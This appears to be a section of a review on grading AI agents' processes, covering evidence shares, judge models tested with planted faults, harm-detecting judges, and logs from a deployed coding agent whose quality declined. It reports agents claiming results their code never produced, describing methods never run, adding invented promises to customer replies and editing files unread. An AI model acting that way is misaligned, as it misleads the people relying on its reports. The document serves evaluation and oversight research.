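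In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) asked which steps a person would need to see to trace or verify an agent's answer. They took 96 runs of web-browsing agents from public logs. In 22 runs, OpenAI's o3 looked for information on the open web, and in the other 74, Claude Sonnet 4 carried out tasks on particular websites. Two researchers independently labelled all 1,177 steps, with a kappa of 0.803, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

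The average run had 12.26 steps, of which 3.09 (25.2%) were needed. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and unproductive searches. Agents visited 5.18 pages on average, and 2.20 of those contained a needed step.

It would be a mistake to conclude that an evidence share of about 25% is normal, or to use that figure as a minimum. A needed step is different from an evidence-gathering call, and a step can be one without being the other:

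| Step | Evidence-gathering call? | Needed to verify the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page that contains the answer | yes | yes |
| Search along a route the agent later abandons | yes | no |
| Scroll down a page to look for a link | yes, under a broad definition | no |
| Click a filter that limits results to one city | perhaps not, if the grader labels clicks as actions | yes |

Nearly everything a browsing agent does is a search for information. If evidence gathering is defined broadly, a run of 12 browsing steps has an evidence share of 100% and would pass any minimum, even if only three steps matter to the answer. If the tester counted only needed steps, the average run would fall far short of a 60% minimum, although the agent may have done nothing wrong.

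The annotators also knew the final answer and could work back to the steps behind it, whereas an agent doesn't know in advance which search will succeed. An agent that finds the right page on its third try has a lower share of needed steps than one that guesses it immediately. Rewarding a high share would therefore favour agents that stop at the first plausible result.

The 25.2% figure covers both right and wrong answers. On the full benchmarks, the two agents were right 38.8% and 40.0% of the time, so many of the 96 answers were probably wrong. A needed step shows where an answer came from, even if the source is wrong, such as a page for the wrong city. The figure therefore can't show whether agents with a higher share of needed steps answer better. Both models date from 2025, and newer agents may spend fewer steps on navigation and failed attempts.

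Picking out the needed steps helped people check the answers faster. The researchers built a tool that uses a language model to find the pages behind an answer and shows them with the relevant parts highlighted. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with the tool and half with an ordinary list of links. They reached the correct answer in 46 of 56 cases with the tool and in 42 of 56 without it. The correct cases took an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. The time difference is statistically significant, but the difference of four correct answers could easily be due to chance.

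### Research agents with similar accuracy

Process scores can also separate agents that give correct answers about equally often. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested nine research agents on 500 questions, a fifth of which contained planted misleading information. They scored each run as follows:

```
utility = correct × √(efficiency × quality)
quality = (grounding + recovery) / 2
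```

`correct` is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Efficiency falls when the agent takes resource-intensive or repetitive steps. Recovery measures how quickly the agent finds useful material again after misleading information. For grounding, a language model estimates how likely the cited evidence is to support each claim in the answer. The formula takes the geometric mean of these probabilities, so one unsupported claim can bring the whole score close to zero.

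| Agent | Accuracy | Efficiency | Grounding | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.2% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 75.4% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.8% | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| AgentFounder-30B | 60.1% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| ReSum-GRPO | 58.8% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

AgentFounder and ReSum were almost equally accurate, but AgentFounder's claims were better supported. DeepSeek was the most accurate of the open models, but its utility was much lower than AgentFounder's, mostly because of inefficiency and only a little because of poor evidence.

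Agents with higher accuracy mostly had better grounding too. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between accuracy and grounding is 0.90, compared with 0.33 between accuracy and efficiency. But nine agents is a small sample, and an agent built on a better model may both find more answers and cite its sources better.

The utility figures don't fit the formula. A wrong answer scores 0, so AgentFounder, which is right 60.1% of the time, should average at most about 0.60, but its reported utility is 0.81. Eight of the nine agents have a utility above their accuracy. Chen and colleagues may have averaged over correct answers only, but they don't explain the difference. Putting their published averages and accuracy into the formula gives about 0.54 for AgentFounder and about 0.50 for DeepSeek. AgentFounder still leads, but by much less. Chen and colleagues also don't report comparing their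 process scores with human judgements.

Some research tasks have no answer to score. Fei, Liu and colleagues built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields for *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026). Each task described the state of the field and an unsolved problem, and the agent had to plan a study, carry it out, write it up and review its own report. Only 30 tasks had a result that a program could measure. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps each. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

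Experts read full transcripts together with the code, data and reports the agents produced, and grouped the faults they found into 45 patterns. An agent could, for example, report a result that its code did not produce, or describe a method that the logs showed it never ran. A grader who scored only the report would miss both faults, but one who compared the report with the code and logs could find them without knowing the right scientific answer.

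Three experts labelled a sample of 50 runs and reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round, after using the earlier rounds to refine the categories, so agreement on a fresh sample might be lower. An AI judge that could open the files and run the code then labelled all 800 runs. It agreed with the experts more closely than a language model that saw only the transcript did (a kappa of 0.75 against 0.53).

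Fei and colleagues conclude that the agents don't reliably compare what they produced with what they found, or revise it when the two disagree. They blame the models rather than the agent programs that run them, because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and program. The design can't separate the two, since no model ran under more than one program. Six ran under Claude Code, and the other two each had its own. For the 70 tasks without a measurable result, the study also can't show whether runs with fewer process faults produced better science.

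### When difficulty affects both process and outcome

Task difficulty alone can create a correlation between process and outcome. Suppose agents attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and reading before answering has no effect on whether they succeed. They read first on 90 of the easy tasks and 50 of the hard ones, and they succeed on 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones.

| | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
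|---|---|---|---|
| Agent read first | 90 easy + 50 hard | 72 + 15 = 87 | 62% |
| Agent did not read | 10 easy + 50 hard | 8 + 15 = 23 | 38% |

A tester who saw only the totals would credit reading with 24 points it didn't contribute. If agents instead read more on hard tasks, the bias reverses, and reading may look useless or harmful even when it helps.

Comparing runs on the same task removes this problem, and AgentLens partly does so by giving each task its own reference. Sahoo and colleagues also checked whether passing runs scored lower on harder tasks, measuring difficulty by the share of runs that failed. They found no correlation (0.00). On the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, the models ranked in the same order by quality as on the full set. Easy tasks therefore don't explain GPT-4o's good quality score. But both checks used only passing runs, and the researchers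 had already dropped the tasks with fewer than five passes, so difficulty may still contribute to the gap between passes and failures.

Even on a single task, a stronger model may be both more careful and more often right. Comparing repeated runs by the same model on the same task would also remove that influence, and the AgentLens data contain enough runs to do this, about five for each model and task. The comparison would still not account for differences that arise within a run, such as a poor first search that leads to both a messy transcript and a wrong answer.

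The correlations support using process scores to decide which transcripts a person should read first. Among correct results, a low score can point to an untested fix or a false statement to a customer, which the reviewer can then confirm or rule out. The correlations don't support failing a correct run on its process score alone, since some low scores came from sound but unusual work. They also don't show how much an agent would improve if it had to gather more evidence. In Roh and Han's experiment, the ordinary transcripts overstated that gain.

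## Tests of the graders themselves

Any comparison of process with outcome depends on the grader judging the process correctly. Testers can check a grader against people's labels, as Sahoo and colleagues did for AgentLens, but labelling long transcripts takes time, and people miss things too. It takes less work to start with a transcript known to be sound, introduce one fault into a copy, such as by deleting a read, and give the grader both versions. The tester knows the correct verdicts in advance.

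### Recall and false alarms

A grader's recall is the share of faulty transcripts it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound transcripts it flags. Suppose a tester has transcripts of 100 sound code audits and makes faulty copies of 50 of them, deleting from each copy the tool call that read the evidence for one finding. If the grader flags 40 of the 50 copies and 30 of the 100 originals, its recall is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 30%.

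This judge would be of little use where most audits are sound. If 50 out of 1,000 audits were faulty, it would flag about 40 of those and 285 of the 950 sound ones, so only 12% of its flags would be correct.

Its recall may also overstate what it notices. Suppose 28 of the 30 originals it flagged were among the 50 that the tester copied. The judge then objected to 28 of those audits before anyone had altered them, and the planted fault accounts for only 12 more flags:

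```
paired difference = share of faulty copies flagged
                    − share of their originals flagged
                  = 40/50 − 28/50 = 24 points
```

A judge that flags every transcript has a recall of 100% and a paired difference of 0.

### Six planted faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applied this method to a simulated support desk for an online shop. The agent has to identify the customer, look up the order, read the item's refund policy and confirm that the customer is eligible. It then either refunds the exact amount authorised or passes the case to a person, and replies to the customer. A script produced 100 correct runs. A program then made 300 faulty runs, each with one of six faults, by editing a correct run and replaying the tool calls so that every result came from the simulated shop. The shop pays a refund even if the agent skipped the eligibility check,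 so a run can break the procedure and still end with the right payment.

Two of the judges used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. One received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. The other received every step and instructions to check each one against the procedure.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Flagged by reply-only judge | Paired difference | Flagged by step-checking judge |
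|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of reading the policy | no | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | no | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Paid a refund without checking eligibility | no | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunded more than the authorised amount | no | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stopped before acting | yes | 100% | +66 | 96% |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | +16 | 18% |
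| None (sound runs) | – | 33% | – | 0% |

For the first four faults, the reply-only judge received the same text as for the sound run, so it could not have detected them. Its recall of up to 76% came from a tendency to flag refunds. It flagged 13 of the 17 sound runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 sound runs in which the agent correctly withheld a refund because the order was expired, non-refundable or another customer's. Of the four faults, the two with the highest recall occur only in runs where a refund is due.

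When Mohammadi repeated the test with the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on these four faults fell to between 20% and 26%. The judge had never been able to detect these faults, but a tester who looked only at recall might have concluded that it had become much worse at finding them.

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the sound runs. In the first two rows of the table, the agent never read the relevant policy, so this judge reliably noticed missing evidence. Both the extra text and the instruction to check the steps contributed. When the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, it still flagged every refund paid without a check or in the wrong amount. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 runs with an invented product, and only 6 of the 50 in which the agent looked up the order again instead of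 reading the policy. A tester who wants a judge to notice a missing read should tell it to look for one.

### Claims that the judge didn't check

The step-checking judge flagged only 18% of the runs with the fault closest to an unsupported claim, in which the program had added one of four invented sentences to an otherwise correct reply. It caught a false promise of a voucher in all eight runs, but flagged only one of the 42 runs with the other three sentences.

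In one run, the reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no tool result mentioned one. The judge went through the steps in order, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and called the run sound with a stated confidence of 0.92. The judge's instructions included the rule that a reply may assert only what the observations support. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented content in its explanation and accepted it. A separate pass that checks each sentence of the reply for a source might work better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

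Asking the judge three times and taking the majority verdict didn't help. It took 30 seconds per run instead of 10 and caught slightly fewer invented promises than asking once. The majority verdict missed this fault 42 times, and in 32 of those cases all three verdicts were wrong.

A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its verdicts were useless despite its 99% recall. Its explanations were more useful, because it named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty runs it flagged.

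Mohammadi also ran a program with eight fixed rules. It caught every example of four faults and raised no false alarms on the scripted runs, but missed the replacement of the policy read and the invented promises. An extra rule that required the script's exact order of calls caught all 50 missing policy reads, but it also rejected 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the other rules had passed. In 25 of those 27, the agent had handed the case to a person more than once. This supports Anthropic's warning about rigid paths, although 17 of the 27 runs also lacked an eligibility check, so some of the rejections were justified.

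That real agent, also built on Qwen2.5, stopped before completing the task in 13 of its 60 runs. The step-checking judge caught only six of these, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same set of tests. In the seven runs it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded like a resolution. The planted version ended with "I am looking into this and will get back to you", which is much easier to recognise as unfinished. Thirteen runs is a small sample, and the same model acted as agent and judge, but a team shouldn't assume that recall on planted faults will hold for its own agents.

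### Does a judge prefer the longer run?

A judge that favours long transcripts would reward padding even if no rule counted the agent's calls. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a test for this bias. The tester takes a sound transcript, adds repeated steps to a copy and asks the judge which is better. The judge should choose the original, because the longer version contains nothing new. The tester then swaps the order and asks again, because some judges tend to favour the version they see first.

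The software defines nine such alterations. One inserts a call to a tool that doesn't exist, another changes an argument in a call, and a third removes a required argument. Others drop a step, cut the run off halfway or alter a tool result. For padded transcripts, the bias score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the longer run. For invented tools, the score is the share in which it prefers the transcript without them.

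KC reports results only for ordinary written answers, not for agent transcripts. The judge, a compressed Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 comparisons in English (7.5%), 7 of 40 in both Arabic and Swahili (17.5%), and 10 of 40 in Hindi (25%). The 40 comparisons per language came from ten source answers, two amounts of padding and two orders. They are enough to show that the bias can occur, but too few to compare languages reliably. A tester can't use the English result to estimate how often a judge would prefer a padded code audit.

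The combined reliability score gives little weight to padding bias:

```
reliability = (0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × order consistency)
              × (1 − 0.8 × |position bias|)
              × (1 − 0.7 × max(0, 2v − 1))
```

Here `v` is the share of padded answers that the judge prefers. Choosing a padded answer lowers the accuracy term like any other mistake, but only one in five test items involves padding. The last factor, a separate penalty for padding bias, stays at 1 until `v` exceeds 50%. In the published results, Hindi has the most padding bias and the highest reliability score, 0.714, so a tester who cares about padding should look at `v` itself.

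Repeated steps are also the easiest kind of padding to recognise. An agent that opens twenty unrelated files gets twenty different results, and a judge has to work out that none of them matters. A tester could check whether the judge can do this by inserting reads of real but irrelevant files. Dropping a step makes a transcript worse only if the step was needed. If the agent had read `db.py` twice, removing one read would improve the transcript, but the test would mark the judge wrong for preferring the shorter version.

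### The evidence-bank method

Part of a judge's difficulty is finding the relevant results in a long transcript. *Beyond the Final Answer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that organises them first. Kim and colleagues presented it as TRACE at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. This section calls it the evidence-bank method because Chen and colleagues also use the name TRACE for their unrelated test of research agents.

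The software builds a record of the tool, input and output at each step and adds it to a growing list, the evidence bank. A model judge then uses the bank for two main checks:

```
unsupported(t) = 1 if the agent's thought at step t does not
                 follow from the bank as it stood after step t − 1
efficiency     = records needed for the final answer / all records
```

The check for unsupported thoughts works like an ordering rule. A thought that relies on facts the model learned in training also counts as unsupported. In the code audit, the judge would see that the bank held only one line from `admin.py` when the agent decided the file was flawed.

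Efficiency falls when an agent makes tool calls that its answer doesn't depend on. Three more reads of the changelog, for example, would raise the audit's evidence share but lower its efficiency. Efficiency also falls when a reasonable search finds nothing, so Kim and colleagues calculate it only for runs with a correct answer. A third check is whether the agent tried a sensible alternative after a tool failed.

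They tested the method by planting unnecessary steps and unsupported thoughts in correct transcripts. The table shows how often each judge labelled a step correctly, with the full transcript alone and with the evidence bank.

| Judge | Unnecessary steps, transcript | Unnecessary steps, bank | Unsupported thoughts, transcript | Unsupported thoughts, bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.1% | 94.6% | 89.7% | 95.2% |
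| GPT-4.1 | 81.5% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 95.4% |
| o3-mini | 90.2% | 94.1% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 76.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 55.7% | 70.5% | 89.6% | 93.8% |

The bank helped small judges most, though the 8-billion-parameter model still scored below the others on unnecessary steps. On a second set of transcripts, which tested only unnecessary steps, that model's score rose from 44.6% to 64.1%. The four larger judges' scores changed by less than two points there, and Claude Sonnet 4 got slightly worse. The bank therefore seems to help mainly when the judge can't organise the evidence itself.

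These figures are accuracies, which combine recall and false alarms. If nine steps in ten were sound, a judge that never objected would score 90%, about the same as three of the judges did on unsupported thoughts without the bank. The judges made fewer errors with the bank, but we can't tell from accuracy whether they caught more faults or raised fewer false alarms. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model flagged almost everything in Mohammadi's test. It probably didn't do so here, because the testers had inserted the faults among correct steps, and flagging the correct ones would have lowered its accuracy. The prompt and the task may therefore matter as much as the model's size.

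Kim and colleagues then used four of the judges to score real agents, whose faults were not known in advance. Even when they had the bank, the judges sometimes disagreed widely with each other. For an agent built on the 8-billion Llama model, the score for avoiding unsupported thoughts was 0.68 with Claude as judge and 0.95 with the 70-billion Llama. An agent built on Mistral-7B averaged 0.999 on the same measure because it usually gave up, and its overall accuracy on the tasks was about 1.5%. An agent can score well on this measure by asserting almost nothing, so a team should publish the score together with the share of tasks completed.

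### Judges that must gather evidence

A judge that can call tools could make the same mistake as the agent and give a verdict without looking at the evidence. Two designs from 2026 apply an evidence rule to the judge.

Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, built a judge that investigates whether an agent caused harm. In their test on recorded computer-use runs, the judge must first file a plan listing the violations that could apply to the task. The software blocks every request to read a screen or a file until the plan exists, much as Roh and Han's gate blocks an answer until the agent has read something. The judge then records the result of each check, citing the steps that show it, and may answer that it can't determine what happened.

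The gate makes the judge commit to some questions before it sees the evidence, when it can't yet tell which ones would be convenient. Those questions can still be poor, because even a vague plan would pass the gate. Every judge with tools in this test had to file a plan, so the results don't show how much the gate contributes.

In the study by Setia and colleagues, which used 150 recorded runs, a judge that could not read the agent's reasoning and code made an average of 18.5 evidence-gathering calls, while one that could read them made 7.4. They conclude that a judge stops investigating when it has an account of what happened.

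The judge with both sources made fewer calls but wasn't less accurate on these runs. It found 42 of the 61 harmful ones, compared with 39 for the judge without the agent's account, and both raised false alarms on about 16% of harmless runs. The paper's abstract says that the judge with both sources missed more harm, but the detailed results show this only in the browser tests, where the difference was one case. The tools may also explain part of the drop in calls. One call could return the agent's reasoning, its code and the screen together, while the other judge had to request each screen separately, so the number of calls is a poor measure of diligence for judges, as it is for agents.

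Combining two judges caught more harmful runs. One judge read only the agent's account and a description of the final screen, and the other read only the record of the machine. On the 147 runs where both reached a verdict, the first judge alone caught 41 of the 61 harmful runs. Counting a run as harmful when either judge flagged it raised that to 47, but it also raised false alarms from 6 to 15 of the 86 harmless runs.

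In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) apply a coverage rule to their judge in a study of memory systems, which give an agent notes from earlier work. For each note, the judge decides whether it was relevant, accurate and new to the agent, whether the agent acted on it, and what happened next. A program checks that every judgement cites steps the judge has read in full, and that the judge has covered all the steps the question requires. Fixed rules then turn the judgements into a verdict, which can remain uncertain if there is too little evidence.

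The judge also has to compare each note with what the agent could already see. If the agent had planned an edit before it received a note recommending it, the edit isn't evidence that the agent used the note. In 8,000 coding runs with three memory systems, Xu and colleagues found that agents left between 51% and 80% of the relevant notes unused, depending on the system. A grader that assumed the agent had relied on every delivered note would be wrong about most of them.

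The coverage rule prevents a judge from basing a verdict on steps it never opened. But a judge, like an agent, can read every step without understanding it, so testers still need planted faults or human labels to check its understanding.

### Validating a review of real transcripts

Planted faults cover only mistakes the tester thought of. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for other mistakes by reading hundreds of public agent logs and grouping the problems they found. They compared their findings with published reports from other evaluators, including METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI (the AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST). The comparison can confirm that a kind of problem exists elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how many cases the log readers missed.

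Their first principle is to decide what the review is for, because the purpose determines which errors matter. If a team wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, for example, it expects few cases, and a person can check each one the judge flags. The team should therefore accept some false alarms to avoid missing a deletion.

A team that wants to know how often agents make unsupported claims has to account for both kinds of error. If `p` is the true share of faulty transcripts, `r` the judge's recall and `f` its false-alarm rate, the share it flags is

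```
q = r × p + f × (1 − p)
so p = (q − f) / (r − f)
```

Suppose a judge with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 12% of a company's transcripts. The estimated share with a real fault is (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 3%. Reporting 12% would overstate the problem fourfold. The correction works only if the two rates also hold for the company's transcripts.

To estimate how many faults a judge misses, people have to read some of the transcripts it passed. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and readers confirm a fault in 40. They then read a random 90 of the other 900 and find faults in two, which suggests about 20 faulty transcripts among all 900. The judge's recall is therefore around 40/60, or 67%, though an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain. Reading only the flagged transcripts would have shown how many flags were correct, but readers could not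 have estimated recall from them.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that the log include the grader's input, criteria and decision, because the grader itself can cause results to vary. In Mohammadi's repeated test, for example, the reply-only judge changed its verdict on 111 of the 400 runs after the software update. A contract like Flynt's avoids this kind of change because ordinary code applies it. A team that uses a model judge should record the model, the prompt and the software version, and repeat the tests whenever one of them changes.

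For each kind of fault, the team should report how many faulty copies the judge flagged and how many of their originals it flagged. The overall recall of Mohammadi's step-checking judge would be 86%, which hides its failure on invented promises. The team should report results on real runs in a separate table, with the number of transcripts that people read and how they chose them.

The number of sound transcripts in the test also matters. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%, at the 95% confidence level. If 5% of real transcripts were faulty, a rate of 3.6% would make nearly half of the step-checking judge's flags false. To lower that upper limit to 1%, a team would need about 370 sound transcripts without a false alarm.

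## Logs from deployed agents

Logs from everyday use show how agents behave in real work, but no tester chooses the tasks or decides what to change, as in an experiment. The user picks the tasks, the company behind the agent can update it at any time, and there is rarely an answer key. In 2026, a developer used his logs to argue that a popular coding agent had largely stopped looking at code before changing it.

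The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, complained publicly on GitHub that the tool had become unusable for complex engineering since its February updates. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* dates the complaint to 2 April 2026. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

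The developer Ben Vanik posted the analysis behind the complaint in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). He had Claude Opus 4.6 analyse his logs from four projects between 30 January and 1 April. The logs contained 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls.

### Reads per edit

Vanik's main measure is the number of file reads divided by the number of file edits. A wider version divides all "research" calls by all "mutations", meaning calls that change files. He also counts edits to files that the agent had not read in its "recent tool history". He doesn't define "recent", so this count may include edits to files that the agent read much earlier in a long session.

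| | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 Mar | 8–23 Mar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Research calls per mutation | 8.7 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Counting unread edits is like applying an ordering rule to edits instead of claims. Reads per edit is closer to an evidence share. If mutations consist only of edits and whole-file writes, Vanik's figures imply that research calls fell from about 65% of all calls in the first period to 48% in the third. The first period would have met a 60% minimum, but the third would not.

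These measures describe how the agent worked, so they can't show whether its code got worse. Vanik gives some evidence that it did. He interrupted the agent more often, and he describes edits that put new code between a function and the comment that explained it. But he doesn't report how many edits introduced bugs or failed tests, and interruptions also depend on how closely the user watches.

### The work changed too

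Vanik's use of the agent grew sharply over the same weeks. In February, he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a single software project, but in early March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. His percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period (83 a day) and 14,900 in the third (930 a day). The first row of the table therefore compares a small amount of focused work with a much larger and more varied workload.

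One commenter in the Hacker News thread *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates* thought this growth might explain the decline. Dozens of agents had added more than 100,000 lines of code in a weekend, and the commenter suggested that the code was now too tangled for any agent to maintain. The mix of tasks was also changing among Claude Code users generally. Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half over seven months. Such a shift can change the ratio even if the agent's habits stay the same.

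The weekly figures make it harder to blame the larger workload for the whole fall:

| Week beginning | Reads per edit |
|---|---|
| 26 January | 21.8 |
| 2 February | 6.3 |
| 9 February | 5.2 |
| 16 February | 2.8 |
| 23 February | 3.2 |
| 2 March | 2.5 |
| 9 March | 2.2 |
| 16 March | 1.7 |
| 23 March | 2.0 |
| 30 March | 1.6 |

The ratio had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, when Vanik says he was still running only a few sessions at once. It also stayed low after he cut back. His totals imply roughly 13,000 tool calls for the nine days from 24 March, or about 1,400 a day, close to the 1,200 a day of the first period. If the number of sessions had been the only cause, the ratio should have recovered.

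The same figures raise doubts about the baseline. The largest fall, from 21.8 to 6.3, came during the period Vanik calls good. The 21.8 covers only three days, because the data begin on 30 January, so it may reflect a few sessions spent exploring code. Older logs could have shown what was normal, but Vanik says Claude deleted his January logs.

The logs for February may be incomplete as well. Vanik's usage table has 5,608 user prompts for that month but only 1,498 requests to the model. Each prompt that the agent answers needs at least one request, so many requests are probably missing. That makes his reported 80-fold rise in requests from February to March unreliable. For the same reason, the first period's reads and edits may come from an unrepresentative part of his work.

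### Reads through the shell

Vanik's ratio probably leaves out files that the agent read through the command line. For the first period, the ratio matches the share of calls to Claude Code's Read tool divided by the share to its Edit tool (46.5% / 7.1%). The log records command-line reads as calls to a different tool, Bash.

For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues at the University of Washington collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers, who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex for their own work between September 2025 and June 2026.

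| Share of tool calls | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 47.0% | 69.1% |
| Input to a running command, or waiting for it | – | 21.7% |
| Dedicated file reads | 22.8% | – |
| File edits | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| Whole-file writes | 2.7% | – |

In these logs, Codex has no dedicated tool for reading text files, so a grader that counted reads by tool name would give it a ratio of zero no matter how much code it had examined.

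For Claude Code, the evidence share depends mostly on how shell commands are classified. The share is 28% if only dedicated reads, searches and web look-ups count, and 75% if every shell command counts too, so the true figure is somewhere between.

A later analysis on the SyFI TraceLab website breaks the shell commands down into the programs they ran. Claude's average command ran 5.6 programs. The search program `grep` accounted for 14.3% of the programs run, and `head` and `tail`, which show the beginning and end of a text, for another 13.6%. The researchers conclude that, apart from printing progress messages, the agents overwhelmingly used the shell to read, search and extract parts of files. But agents can also use these programs to shorten the output of a test run, so a grader can't treat every use of `grep` or `tail` as a file read.

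Vanik's read-to-edit ratio would still have fallen if shell reads had been counted, with each shell call as one read. Edits made up 15.4% of his calls in the third period, so there were 5.5 other calls per edit. Even if all of those had been reads, the ratio would have been below the original 6.6. But one command can open several files, so the number of files the agent read may have fallen less than the number of read calls.

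The University of Washington data also give a rough base rate of 1.8 dedicated reads per edit for Claude Code. That is lower than the 2.0 in the period Vanik calls degraded, so a ratio of 2 is not by itself a sign of a broken agent. The comparison can't show whether Vanik's agent got worse, because the developers had different tasks and 63% of the Claude calls or steps in the University of Washington data came from Opus 4.7, a newer model.

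A few very long sessions can also dominate a pooled ratio. In the same data, the median session had 25 tool calls and the average had 101.

Zhu and colleagues removed the text of tool inputs and results from the public version to protect privacy. That text included the file names a grader would need to match reads with edits, so nobody can use the public version to measure how often agents edit files they haven't read.

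### Reads by helper agents

Claude Code can hand part of a task to a helper agent, and it stores the helper's log in a separate file. In one developer's history, *100% of Claude “retries” are subagent spawns, not user retries* (ai-agents-metrics, 2026) found 262 session files, of which 88 were main sessions and 174 belonged to helpers.

Vanik's 6,852 files are unlikely to each be a separate session. He reports 28 to 36 prompts per session and about 18,000 prompts in total, which would make 500 to 650 sessions. Most of the files probably came from helpers or from agents that other software had started.

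This matters most for the count of unread edits, because a file that only a helper has read looks unread in the main agent's log. Vanik doesn't say whether his program combined the helpers' logs with the main agent's. If it didn't, heavier use of helpers could have raised the share of unread edits even if the system as a whole read as much code as before. In March, helpers made 26% of his requests to the model.

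Helpers often do research, so their reads would raise the number of reads per edit if the program included their files, but handing more research to them would lower it if the program left those files out. Vanik could test this with the logs he still has by calculating the ratio separately for main agents and helpers, and for each project.

### Did the agent read less because it reasoned less?

Vanik blames a cut in how much the model reasons before it acts. He couldn't measure this directly in the later logs, because Anthropic began hiding the text of the reasoning in early March. He instead estimated the length of the hidden text from the length of the signature, a string attached to each block of reasoning. In the 7,146 blocks where he could see both, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971.

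By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February. Reads per edit fell over roughly the same weeks, which fits his explanation. The link weakens in March, when the estimate rose slightly, from 560 characters in the first days of the month to 600 after 12 March, while reads per edit fell from 2.5 in the week of 2 March to 1.7 in the week of 16 March.

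Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team replied that hiding the reasoning had changed only the display. He suggested that Claude might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning when it analysed the logs. The signature estimates partly address this objection because they don't require the reasoning text. They still can't show that shorter reasoning caused the agent to read less, because a new model or different tasks could have changed both.

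Claude wrote the report, which matters more for the explanations than for the counts, since anyone with the logs can recalculate the counts. For example, Claude writes that the agent "always read the file first" in the good period, but the report's table lists 72 edits from that period without a recent read. Claude also presents shallow reasoning as the cause of the faults, then admits in a closing note that it can't tell from the inside how deeply it is reasoning.

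Vanik wrote a script to stop the agent from giving up early. When the agent tries to finish, the script searches the agent's last message for phrases such as "should I continue" or "known issue" and sends the agent back to work if it finds one. Vanik reports that the script sent the agent back 173 times between 8 and 25 March, and never before 8 March.

The zero is weak evidence of a change, because the script couldn't intervene before it existed, and Vanik says he had no need for it in the good period. He doesn't describe searching the older messages for the same phrases. Even that comparison would favour his conclusion, because he took each phrase from a specific incident in the later period. The script also flags innocent sentences, such as "I fixed the existing bug". Its five categories add up to 149, but its daily counts add up to 176.

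### Anthropic's postmortem

On 23 April, Anthropic confirmed that Claude Code had become worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes.

| Change | In effect | Overlap with Vanik's logs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | 4 March–7 April | Last four weeks |
| Deleted earlier reasoning on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March–10 April | Last week |
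| Told the agent to keep its messages short | 16–20 April | None |

Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning only once, when a user resumed an idle session, but a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, even while the agent was in the middle of using tools. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its earlier actions. Anthropic believes this caused the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that users reported. The instruction to write less lowered scores by 3% on one of the evaluations Anthropic ran afterwards.

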